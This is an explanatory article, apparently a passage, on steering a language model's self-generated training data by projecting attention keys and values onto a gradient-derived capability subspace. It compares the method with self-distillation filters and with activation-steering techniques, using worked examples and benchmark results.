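# Steering a language model's self-generated training data by projecting its activations onto a capability subspace

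## Activations, projections and training on a model's own text

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train a model on text by people or by a stronger model, but they can also train it on text it wrote itself, which researchers call self-distillation. What the model learns then depends on what that text contains. One way to change the text is to alter the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token, while it writes. Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, do this using a few dozen solved examples from one field, such as school mathematics. They look for the directions in the activations that matter most for a correct answer, remove everything outside those directions at two layers while the model writes, and then train the unaltered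 model on the resulting text.

### From tokens to activations

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a chain of additions. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table. This vector begins the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through every layer of the network. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes a result from the current vector and adds it to the total. After the last layer, another matrix turns the latest token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.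 It then repeats the procedure with the new token added to the end of the text.

An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, in the residual stream or elsewhere. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. Switching off an activation edit restores the original model, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. All the blocks read from the residual stream and add to it, so an edit at one layer also affects later layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a "shared communication channel" between layers.

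Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. Each attention block has several heads. A head multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $i$, the head then compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to that point and mixes their values accordingly:

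$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key, the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

Suppose a model has written `def area(width, height): return width *` and must predict the next token. A useful attention head would produce a query at the asterisk that matches the key at `height`, and the value from that position would raise the score of `height`. Because keys affect where the head attends, editing them can direct attention to the wrong position. Editing the values instead changes the information the head retrieves from the right position.

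### Directions, subspaces and projections

An activation with $d$ numbers is an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, $d$ is 12,288, but two dimensions are enough to show what a projection does. On a sheet of paper, the arrow (3, 4) runs from the centre to the point three units right and four units up. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling the chosen directions and adding the results. One direction, such as "straight right", gives a line through the centre, and two directions that don't lie along the same line give the whole sheet. Orthogonal projection onto the horizontal line moves the tip of the arrow to the nearest point on that line, so (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The arrow (3, −7) also becomes (3, 0), so later steps that use only the projected arrow can't distinguish the two.

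If the columns of a matrix $V$ are $r$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, multiplying an activation $x$ by $P = VV^\top$ keeps the part of $x$ that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. Multiplying by $P$ again changes nothing. The number $r$ is the rank of the projection, and the smaller it is, the more the projection removes.

A steering vector is a fixed direction added to an activation to shift the model's behaviour. Adding (2, 0) to the arrow (3, 4) gives (5, 4) and leaves the vertical part unchanged. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a direction for honesty, found by recording a model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to lie, then subtracting the second set from the first. *From Weights to Activations*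 (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit that researchers could set to make generated text positive or negative. Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, used the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate".

Both operations rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions in activation space represent concepts. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work, even if the hypothesis does not hold for every concept and every layer. That may be enough for adding a vector, but projection deletes every direction outside the chosen subspace, so it also requires the assumption that the task needs none of them.

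### Fine-tuning and self-distillation

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Lowering it makes each token of the answer more probable after the tokens before it. Updating all the weights of a large model is expensive, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so that the layer computes $W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and the rank $r$ is the narrow dimension that $A$ and $B$ share. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. A matrix of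 12,288 by 12,288 has about 151 million entries, while a correction of rank 4 has 98,304. This rank has nothing to do with the rank of a projection. LoRA's rank limits what training can do to the weights, and the projection's rank limits how much of an activation survives while the model writes.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, either from the teacher's text or from its probabilities for each next token. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model or an altered copy of it. Much recent work uses a copy that is given information the student lacks, such as a reference solution or an error message. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two such methods. They found that the reported coding gains of one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, came from testing models on the same problems used to train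 them. When they tested on new problems, the method lowered three models' scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6.

The plainer form of self-distillation, fine-tuning a model on its own text, should at first sight achieve nothing. Adhinarta and colleagues note that minimising the loss above is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the distribution that produced the data and the model's own distribution. If the unaltered model produced the data, that divergence starts at zero. With unlimited samples, training would have nothing to correct, and with a few thousand, it fits random variation in the sample. A systematic improvement has to come from something that makes the training text differ from what the model would normally write. Fine-tuning on unaltered output is therefore a natural control,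 and Hao and colleagues use it under the name Plain Self-Retraining.

### A mixed teacher and the usual remedies

A model's own text reflects its skill at a task, but also its style, formatting habits and mistakes. In one sample from Hao and colleagues, the base model was asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. It wrote code that removes only the first, then a long explanation that wrongly describes the code as removing both. In another, it reached the correct answer of 540 metres to a word problem about a runner, then invented and solved a question about bacteria. The standard loss sums over all tokens without separating skill from the rest, so a hundred tokens of misleading explanation can outweigh one line of code.

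The usual remedy is to score each answer and train more on the good ones. Hao and colleagues multiply the loss for answer $y$ to prompt $q$ by a weight $S(q,y)$, which acts as a filter if it can only be one or zero. STaR (2022) keeps only chains of reasoning that end in the correct answer. For code, a developer can run each program and keep it if it passes its tests. A third option, reward search, uses a scoring model to guide generation towards promising solutions.

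Such filters can work well, and their precision matters. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), code had to pass a strict execution check before it entered the training set, and the gains accumulated over rounds of self-distillation. A strict check with a harvest budget of 8 beat a looser check with a budget of 32, with a quarter of the generation and verification. The model can also check its own solutions. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, judge its solutions in three stages and kept only those that passed every repeated check. Training on the unfiltered solutions lowered the model's scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, while the best filtered settings raised them by 4.2 and 6.7 points.

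Filtering for correct answers requires labels, filtering by execution requires tests, and checking eight candidates as Lee and Liang do takes up to 160 extra model calls per problem. These filters also accept or reject each answer as a whole, so one that looked for 540 metres in the runner problem would keep the text about bacteria too.

### Training on unfiltered text

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did not filter the training solutions for correctness. Their method, Simple Self-Distillation, samples one solution for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removes only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Two sampling settings make this training text differ from the model's normal output. Temperature divides the token scores before the softmax, and a value above one gives less likely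 tokens a better chance. Truncation then excludes all but the most probable tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.6 and kept at most the top 20 tokens, then narrowed these to the smallest group that covered 80 per cent of the probability.

After training, this model solved 55.3 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6 at the first attempt, up from 42.4 per cent. All six models in the study improved, by between 2.1 and 12.9 points. The untrained Qwen model scored only between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent at different temperatures, so better sampling settings alone do not explain the gain.

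Zhang and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. After `if n ==` usually only one token is right, while at the start of a function several approaches may work. Any single temperature is a compromise, because the first kind of position suits a low temperature and the second a high one. Training on truncated samples removes unlikely tokens at both kinds of position but keeps multiple good options at the second. The most striking support comes from a stress test at temperature 2.0 without truncation. About 62 per cent of the training samples contained no usable code, and many trailed off into multilingual gibberish, yet the trained model still reached 48.1 per cent. A higher score after self-distillation is therefore poor evidence that the training text was good.

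These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and Liang, who found that unfiltered training did harm. The two teams used different versions of the model and different problems. Lee and Liang also sampled at temperature 0.8 with lighter truncation, so their method may have lacked the reshaping that Zhang and colleagues credit for their gains.

Unfiltered training can also pass on habits. After training on programming problems alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7 to 0.3 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues found that it often produced a block of code without giving a final number.

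### Three questions and six benchmarks

Editing activations changes the computation that produces the token probabilities, whereas temperature is applied when the model picks a token and filtering happens after it has written the text. Editing doesn't require judging each answer, but its effects are harder to predict. The first question is what the edit changes in the text, and whether it removes the filler while preserving the skill. The second is whether the student's gains transfer to tasks other than the one that supplied the examples. The third is how to detect unintended changes, since a student can pick up traits from text that shows no visible sign of them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

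Hao and colleagues test their method on two benchmarks in each of three fields. They take the calibration examples and training prompts from MBPP, GSM8K and MMLU, which they also use for testing. They use the other three benchmarks only for testing.

| Benchmark | Content | Score | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short Python problems with automatic tests | share solved at the first attempt | 257 |
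| CodeAlpaca | general coding instructions | negative log-likelihood of a reference answer (lower is better) | 100 |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems in several steps | exact final number | 100 |
| SVAMP | reworded variants of simple arithmetic problems | exact final number | 100 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | correct letter | 200 |
| BBH | hard reasoning tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection | exact match after clean-up | 300 |

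The CodeAlpaca score measures how probable a reference answer is under the model. Another model wrote those references, so a better score does not necessarily mean better programs. The test sets are also small. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of five percentage points, so a gap of two or three points on GSM8K or SVAMP may come from the choice of questions alone.

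## How a capability subspace is extracted from calibration examples

Hao and colleagues use a small set of solved problems (50 in mathematics, 50 multiple-choice questions and 20 programming tasks) to decide which directions to keep. They run each problem and its answer through the unaltered model and measure how strongly the probability of the correct answer depends on each key and value. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest model in the study, the extraction takes 3.5 seconds of a run that lasts about 70 minutes. It produces four fixed projection matrices, one for the keys and one for the values at each of two layers.

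The method needs less than 5 per cent labelled data, as a later version of the paper states, although the first version incorrectly described it as working "without any external signal". The 50 solved mathematics problems equal 0.7 per cent of the 7,473 training prompts. The share is 2.5 per cent for the multiple-choice questions and 4.3 per cent for code, which has only 464 training prompts. The training prompts need no answers, because nobody checks what the model writes for them.

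### Choosing the tokens that count

Suppose a calibration example asks what a farmer earns from nine eggs at two dollars each, and the solution ends with "9 × 2 = 18. The answer is 18." The standard loss would count every token of this solution, but Hao and colleagues count only the correctness span, the tokens that determine whether the answer is right. In MMLU, this is the single letter after "Answer:". In GSM8K, it is the final number, usually one to three tokens. In MBPP, it is 5 to 20 tokens from the assertions, lines of test code such as `assert square(3) == 9`.

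Let $z^{(n)}$ be the tokens of calibration example $n$, question and answer together, and let $\mathcal{S}^{(n)}$ be the positions in its correctness span. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}^{(n)} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{(n)}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{S}^{(n)}} \log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\!\left(z_t^{(n)} \mid z_{<t}^{(n)}\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the original weights and $|\mathcal{S}^{(n)}|$ is the number of tokens in the span. Dividing by this number stops an example with 20 assertion tokens from counting more than one with five.

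The model predicts each of these tokens after reading everything before it. GSM8K solutions usually compute the final number shortly before stating it, so if the calibration answer includes the working, the model can reach a low loss by copying that number. The loss would then mostly measure how well the model finds a result in a finished solution. The loss for code has a similar weakness, since it measures how well the model predicts the tests and only indirectly how well it writes the program.

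### Measuring sensitivity

A gradient is a list of slopes. In ordinary training, each slope gives the change in the loss for a small change in one weight, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. Hao and colleagues leave the weights alone and compute the slopes for the keys and values:

$$g_{K,t}^{(\ell,n)} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}^{(n)}}{\partial K_t^{(\ell,n)}}, \qquad g_{V,t}^{(\ell,n)} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}^{(n)}}{\partial V_t^{(\ell,n)}}$$

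Here $K_t^{(\ell,n)}$ is the key of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, a vector of $d_k$ numbers, and $V_t^{(\ell,n)}$ is the value, a vector of $d_v$ numbers. Each gradient has as many entries as its activation. By default, $\ell$ is either the middle or the last layer (12 or 24 in a 24-layer model). One forward pass and one backward pass per example give the gradients for every token at both layers.

Although the loss covers only a few tokens, earlier tokens also have gradients, because attention carries information from them to the answer. The attention formula shows what these gradients contain. For a single head, let $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ be the mixture of values that the head retrieves at position $i$, and let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$. The chain rule then gives

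$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, u_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, \big[u_i \cdot (v_j - o_i)\big]\, q_i$$

A token's value has a large gradient if later positions attend to it and what they retrieve affects the answer. The gradient of a key is a weighted sum of queries, and a query has a large weight if paying more attention to that token would change the answer's probability. The directions that the method keeps for keys are thus directions in which the relevant queries point. (Qwen and Llama models also rotate keys and queries according to their position, which the formula leaves out.)

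Tokens after the correctness span can't affect it, since the model reads from left to right, and their gradients are zero.

### From gradients to a projection

The next step stacks all the key gradients from one layer into a matrix with one row per token:

$$G_K^{(\ell)} \in \mathbb{R}^{M \times d_k}, \qquad M = \sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $T_n$ is the number of tokens in example $n$. Fifty examples of 200 tokens each would give 10,000 rows. The value gradients go into a separate matrix $G_V^{(\ell)}$.

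These rows contain less independent information than their number suggests. At the last layer, only the positions that predict a token in the correctness span can affect the loss. If the span is a single letter, there is only one such position, so the sum for $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial v_j$ has one term, and every value gradient from that example is a multiple of the same vector $u_i$. So for a head with its own values, 50 multiple-choice questions supply at most 50 independent directions at this layer, however long the questions are.

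Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the rows are largest overall. It factors the matrix as

$$G_K^{(\ell)} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ of $V$ are the right-singular vectors, perpendicular unit vectors in the space of keys. (This $V$ has nothing to do with the values in attention.) The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$, and $U$ records how much each token contributes to each direction. The method has no further use for $U$. If $g_m$ is row $m$ of the matrix, then

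$$\sigma_j^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} (g_m \cdot v_j)^2$$

The vector $v_1$ is the unit vector that makes this sum as large as possible, $v_2$ does the same among the directions perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. Hao and colleagues keep the first $r$ columns as a matrix $V_r$ and build the orthogonal projection

$$P_K^{(\ell)} = V_r V_r^\top$$

They build $P_V^{(\ell)}$ from the value gradients in the same way.

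Because the sum squares each term, a gradient and its opposite contribute equally. The subspace therefore contains the directions that affect the answer, but it doesn't indicate which way along them is better. A steering vector, by contrast, has a sign, and reversing it should reverse the effect.

### An example in three dimensions

Take a model whose keys have three numbers, and suppose the calibration examples give four gradient rows:

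$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^\top G = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are the square roots of the diagonal entries on the right, about 2.83, 1 and 0.1, and the right-singular vectors are the three coordinate axes. Keeping one or two directions gives

$$P_{r=1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{r=2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

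Averaging the rows instead would give (0, 0.25, 0.025), which has no component along the first axis because 2 and −2 cancel, even though the loss is most sensitive to that axis.

An energy rule chooses $r$ automatically by keeping the fewest directions whose squared singular values add up to a given share of the total. Here the total is 9.01. The first direction accounts for 88.8 per cent of it and the first two for 99.9 per cent, so a 90 per cent rule keeps two.

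Projecting the key (0.5, 4, 1) with $r = 1$ gives (0.5, 0, 0), and its length falls from 4.15 to 0.5. With $r = 2$ it becomes (0.5, 4, 0) and keeps almost all its length. This key is largest along the second axis, but the loss is most sensitive to the first, so ranking directions by activation size would have led to a different choice. Large activations can also have little effect on the loss in real attention heads. If part of a key is perpendicular to every query that the head compares it with, that part has no effect on attention and a gradient of zero, however large it is.

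Sensitivity is also a local measure, because a slope describes the effect of a small change. The projection in this example removes four units along an axis where one of the tokens has a slope of 1, and the original slopes may no longer apply after such a large change. A direction with a small gradient can still matter a great deal if the projection removes it completely.

Some indirect evidence suggests that gradients and activations pick out different things. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) ranked example texts for a concept, first by a gradient-based estimate of how much each text contributes to the model's representation of the concept, then by how far the text's activations point in the concept's direction. The rank correlation was 0.317 across texts and 0.504 across layers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their gradients were for weights and included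 a correction for the curvature of the loss, so the result doesn't carry over directly to keys and values.

Dixon and colleagues also rescale the gradient of each contrasting example to length one before averaging, so that no example dominates just because its gradient is large. The SPD formulas have no such step. The gradient of this kind of loss starts from the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct token, so examples that the model already confidently gets right add little, and examples that it gets badly wrong tend to add the most. This may be useful if the hard examples are informative, but it makes the method vulnerable to a wrong label. If the last row above were (0, 0, 10), the third axis would become the top direction because of a single token. But if every row were rescaled to length one, the 90 per cent rule would keep all three directions, including the one that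 hardly affects the loss.

### Loss, rank and calibration size

Hao and colleagues tested their choice of tokens on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by extracting the subspace with the standard loss over the whole answer instead of the correctness span alone, then generating text and fine-tuning as usual. The student scored 13.3 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 23.0 per cent using the correctness span and 11.0 per cent for the untrained model. On MBPP, it scored 12.9 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent using the correctness span and 17.0 per cent for the untrained model, so the whole-answer subspace left the student worse at code than no training.

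The difference on MBPP is about four standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent, so it's unlikely to come from the choice of test problems. On GSM8K, with only 100 questions, the difference is just under two standard errors. In the first version of the paper, the correctness span also led by eight points on SVAMP, three on BBH and one on MMLU. I would expect a small gap on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is little more than a letter and the two losses are nearly the same. By that reasoning, much of the three-point gap on BBH could be noise.

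This ablation compares the final students. It shows that the choice of tokens matters, at least for code, but a student could be better either because the subspace captured more of the skill or because the projection did less damage to the text.

By default, the subspace keeps half of all directions, which would be 64 for a key of 128 numbers. Hao and colleagues call the subspace low-rank, but the LoRA corrections in the same experiments have rank 8. Even a random half of the directions would keep about 71 per cent of the length of a typical vector with no preferred direction. Hao and colleagues also tried keeping 25 and 75 per cent of directions, and setting the rank by energy rules. A fixed share keeps the same number of directions whether the gradients are concentrated in five of them or spread over a hundred. If the gradients are concentrated, there is little reason to keep most of the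 subspace's directions based on the calibration examples.

The number of calibration examples made surprisingly little difference. The table gives the student's scores in per cent, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Calibration examples | GSM8K | SVAMP | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 11.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 | 32.7 |
| 20 | 22.0 ± 2.0 | 26.0 ± 0.0 | 47.7 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 0.6 |
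| 50 (default) | 23.0 ± 2.6 | 32.3 ± 1.2 | 49.7 ± 0.6 | 38.1 ± 0.6 |
| 100 | 20.3 ± 2.1 | 31.7 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 0.0 | 35.1 ± 1.3 |
| 200 | 22.0 ± 2.6 | 28.3 ± 1.2 | 48.7 ± 0.6 | 38.5 ± 1.0 |
| 500 | 22.3 ± 1.0 | 29.7 ± 1.2 | 49.3 ± 0.6 | 38.5 ± 0.6 |

Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 500 brought no clear gain on any benchmark. Scores on SVAMP and BBH were somewhat lower with 20 examples than with 50, but the BBH score was also lower with 100, so there is no steady trend. The default has the best score in three of the four columns. If the team chose it after seeing these results, its scores will be slightly inflated.

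Hao and colleagues conclude that a small calibration set is enough to find a useful subspace. The results could also be flat because the exact subspace matters little, since any two subspaces that each keep half of the directions may overlap substantially. Controls that shuffle the labels or project onto the discarded directions can help distinguish these explanations.

### Difference of class means

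Most steering vectors come from a simpler calculation. Like the honesty direction described earlier, they are the difference between the average activations of two classes of examples:

$$v = \frac{1}{|C_+|}\sum_{n \in C_+} h_n \;-\; \frac{1}{|C_-|}\sum_{n \in C_-} h_n$$

Here $h_n$ is the activation for example $n$ at one layer. The classes $C_+$ and $C_-$ might be successful and failed attempts at a task, or texts with and without a certain behaviour. Each example needs only a class label. Unlike SPD, the method needs no reference answer, correctness span, or backward pass. But it needs examples of both classes, whereas SPD can work from correct answers alone.

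Subtraction removes what the two classes have in common on average and leaves every other difference between them in the vector, including any the researcher did not intend. For example, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", which is right for "Alice is a friend of Bob" followed by "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

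Success on the contradiction problems coincided almost perfectly with answering "contradiction", so the difference vector between successes and failures mostly represented that label. When Yuan and Vlachos added this vector only on problems the model had failed, accuracy rose from 0 to 100 per cent. When they added it on problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because the model began to reject valid inferences.

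Yuan and Vlachos also extracted a vector with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, but this did not help. Accuracy on the same kind of problem fell to 44.2 per cent. The fault was in the examples, which did not separate the skill from the label.

SPD could have a related problem with multiple-choice questions. Its loss on these questions depends on a single letter, so directions that separate A from B are likely to rank high, especially at the last layer. The projection keeps such directions without pushing the model towards one letter, so it shouldn't cause the same collapse. But the subspace might preserve how the model chooses a letter better than it preserves the knowledge behind the choice.

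An average can also be a poor summary of its examples. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, let $d_n$ be the activation with the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences, and their agreement with it is

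$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{d_n \cdot v}{\lVert d_n\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This equals 1 if all the differences point the same way. Braun found that steering was more reliable when agreement was higher, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were further apart along $v$. A researcher can check both before steering. The formula for $v$ gives a vector even when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

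Braun also compared seven types of prompt for collecting the activations. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A vector that works is therefore not necessarily the model's only representation of a behaviour, and the same caution applies to a subspace.

The average also gives every example the same weight, even if some barely express the concept. Dixon and colleagues instead weighted examples by their estimated influence, in a method that rescales and shifts each activation value to match a target distribution. When they used it to suppress toxic language in Gemma-2-2B, a judge model rated 1.8 per cent of continuations as toxic, down from 9.5 per cent with equal weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share fell from 10.1 to 5.2 per cent. But with a simpler version of the method, the weights cut Llama's success at bringing up everyday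 objects from 25.1 to 2.9 per cent and its MMLU score from 43.1 to 28.9 per cent.

### Contrastive covariance subspaces

If a class average picks up an unwanted topic or style, examples of other classes can help to identify it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that does this explicitly. The method needs examples from several concept classes, each labelled with its class, but no labels for the topics or styles it is meant to remove.

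The method averages the activations over all tokens of a prompt at one layer, which gives one vector $h$ per prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the mean for class $c$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all classes, the grand mean and the displacement of the target class $t$ are

$$\mu_G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mu_c, \qquad \delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$$

The displacement is already a steering vector, since it points from the average class to the target. Xenos and colleagues then compute a scatter matrix for each class, where $n_c$ is the number of prompts in the class:

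$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{n=1}^{n_c} (h_{c,n} - \mu_G)(h_{c,n} - \mu_G)^\top$$

For any unit vector $w$, the number $w^\top S_c w$ is the average squared distance of the class from the grand mean along $w$. It is large if the class varies a lot in that direction or if its mean lies far out. The method subtracts the average scatter of the other classes, $\mathcal{N}_t$, from that of the target:

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} S_c$$

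The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the other classes count. The eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the $k$ largest eigenvalues form the columns of a matrix $W$. They are the directions in which the target scatters most compared with the other classes. The final steering vector is the displacement projected onto them:

$$v_t = W W^\top \delta_t$$

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let the first axis stand for the concept and the second for a topic that happens to be common in the target examples, so that $\delta_t = (2, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, suppose

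$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & -8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The other classes vary widely in topic, which explains the 10. The top eigenvector is about (0.99, 0.13), and projecting $\delta_t$ onto it gives (2.10, 0.28). The projection leaves the concept part of the vector nearly unchanged and reduces the topic part by more than two thirds.

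Xenos and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which another model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses a concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. One training set had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, the score of the unprojected displacement vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector scored 0.543, which was 88 per cent of its score with the natural mix. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave 0.583. The unprojected vector pointed mostly at the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, compared with 0.071 for the projected vector.

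In the main experiments, the method beat six other activation-steering methods for all three models on all four benchmarks. Projection also raised the AxBench score of an ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 points. But asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to include the concept scored 0.97 on AxBench, while the best steering vector scored 0.78.

The comparison classes determine what the method can remove. If a topic appears only in the target class, the other classes don't vary along it, and the formula treats it as part of the concept. The method can also remove too much if a comparison class is closely related to the target, because subtracting that class's scatter penalises directions the two concepts share. Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten extra concepts gave most of the benefit. The average score peaked at 0.814 with 20 and declined with 50, possibly because a larger pool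 brings in more related concepts and noise.

With only two classes, the grand mean lies halfway between the class means, so their displacements from it are equal and opposite and contribute the same term to both scatter matrices. At $\lambda = 1$ these terms cancel, and the method can use only the difference between the two classes' internal spreads. Xenos and colleagues warn that estimates of spread become unstable with very little data. This could be a problem for a calibration set of 20 to 50 examples in a model whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

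Contrastive covariance steering and SPD both use an orthogonal projection. Xenos and colleagues project the steering vector once, before generation, and then add the result to the activations, whereas Hao and colleagues project the keys and values for every token. Hao and colleagues also extract their subspace without a comparison class. Their formulas therefore don't separate directions that matter for predicting almost any text from those that matter only for arithmetic, and both kinds can rank equally high in the gradients.

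## What projecting or adding does inside the model during generation

Hao and colleagues project keys and values, while most steering methods add a vector, usually to the residual stream. Both edits can make a model write worse text, but in different ways.

### Keeping, removing and adding

Let $h$ be an activation written as a row of $d$ numbers, $P$ the orthogonal projection onto a subspace of rank $r$, and $v$ a steering vector. The three basic edits are

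$$\text{keep: } h \to hP, \qquad \text{remove: } h \to h - hP = h(I - P), \qquad \text{add: } h \to h + \alpha v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength. In the earlier example, keeping the horizontal line turned the arrow (3, 4) into (3, 0). Removing that line instead gives (0, 4).

| Edit | What it preserves | What it destroys or changes | Its own settings |
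|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | the part inside the subspace | everything outside; the length stays the same or shrinks | subspace and rank |
| Remove | the part outside the subspace | everything inside; the length stays the same or shrinks | subspace and rank |
| Add | all differences between activations | the position of every activation, and usually its length | direction and strength |

Subtracting $\alpha v$ undoes an addition, but what a projection deletes cannot be recovered. Keeping $r$ directions is the same as removing the other $d - r$, though researchers who remove a subspace often delete only one direction out of thousands, whereas SPD deletes half of them by default.

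All three edits also require choosing a layer, a type of activation and token positions. Finding good settings by trial and error takes many runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a full search for an additive vector covered 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Hundia and colleagues shortened the search by ranking layers by how far apart the two classes of training activations lie along the vector, relative to their spread. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97 per cent of the best available improvement. For longer written answers, the median was between 90 and 100 per cent, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

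SPD has no strength setting, so only the rank determines how much its projection removes. When the projection kept a quarter, half and three quarters of the directions, the student scored 19.0, 23.0 and 18.0 per cent on GSM8K, and 33.0, 32.3 and 28.3 per cent on SVAMP. With 100 questions per test, these gaps are too small to establish a best rank, but there is no sign that a milder projection produces a better student.

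### SPD's hook in one attention step

At a hooked layer, the model computes queries, keys and values as usual. The hook then replaces the keys and values with

$$\widetilde{K} = K P_K, \qquad \widetilde{V} = V P_V$$

The queries stay unchanged, and the rest of the attention step runs as usual.

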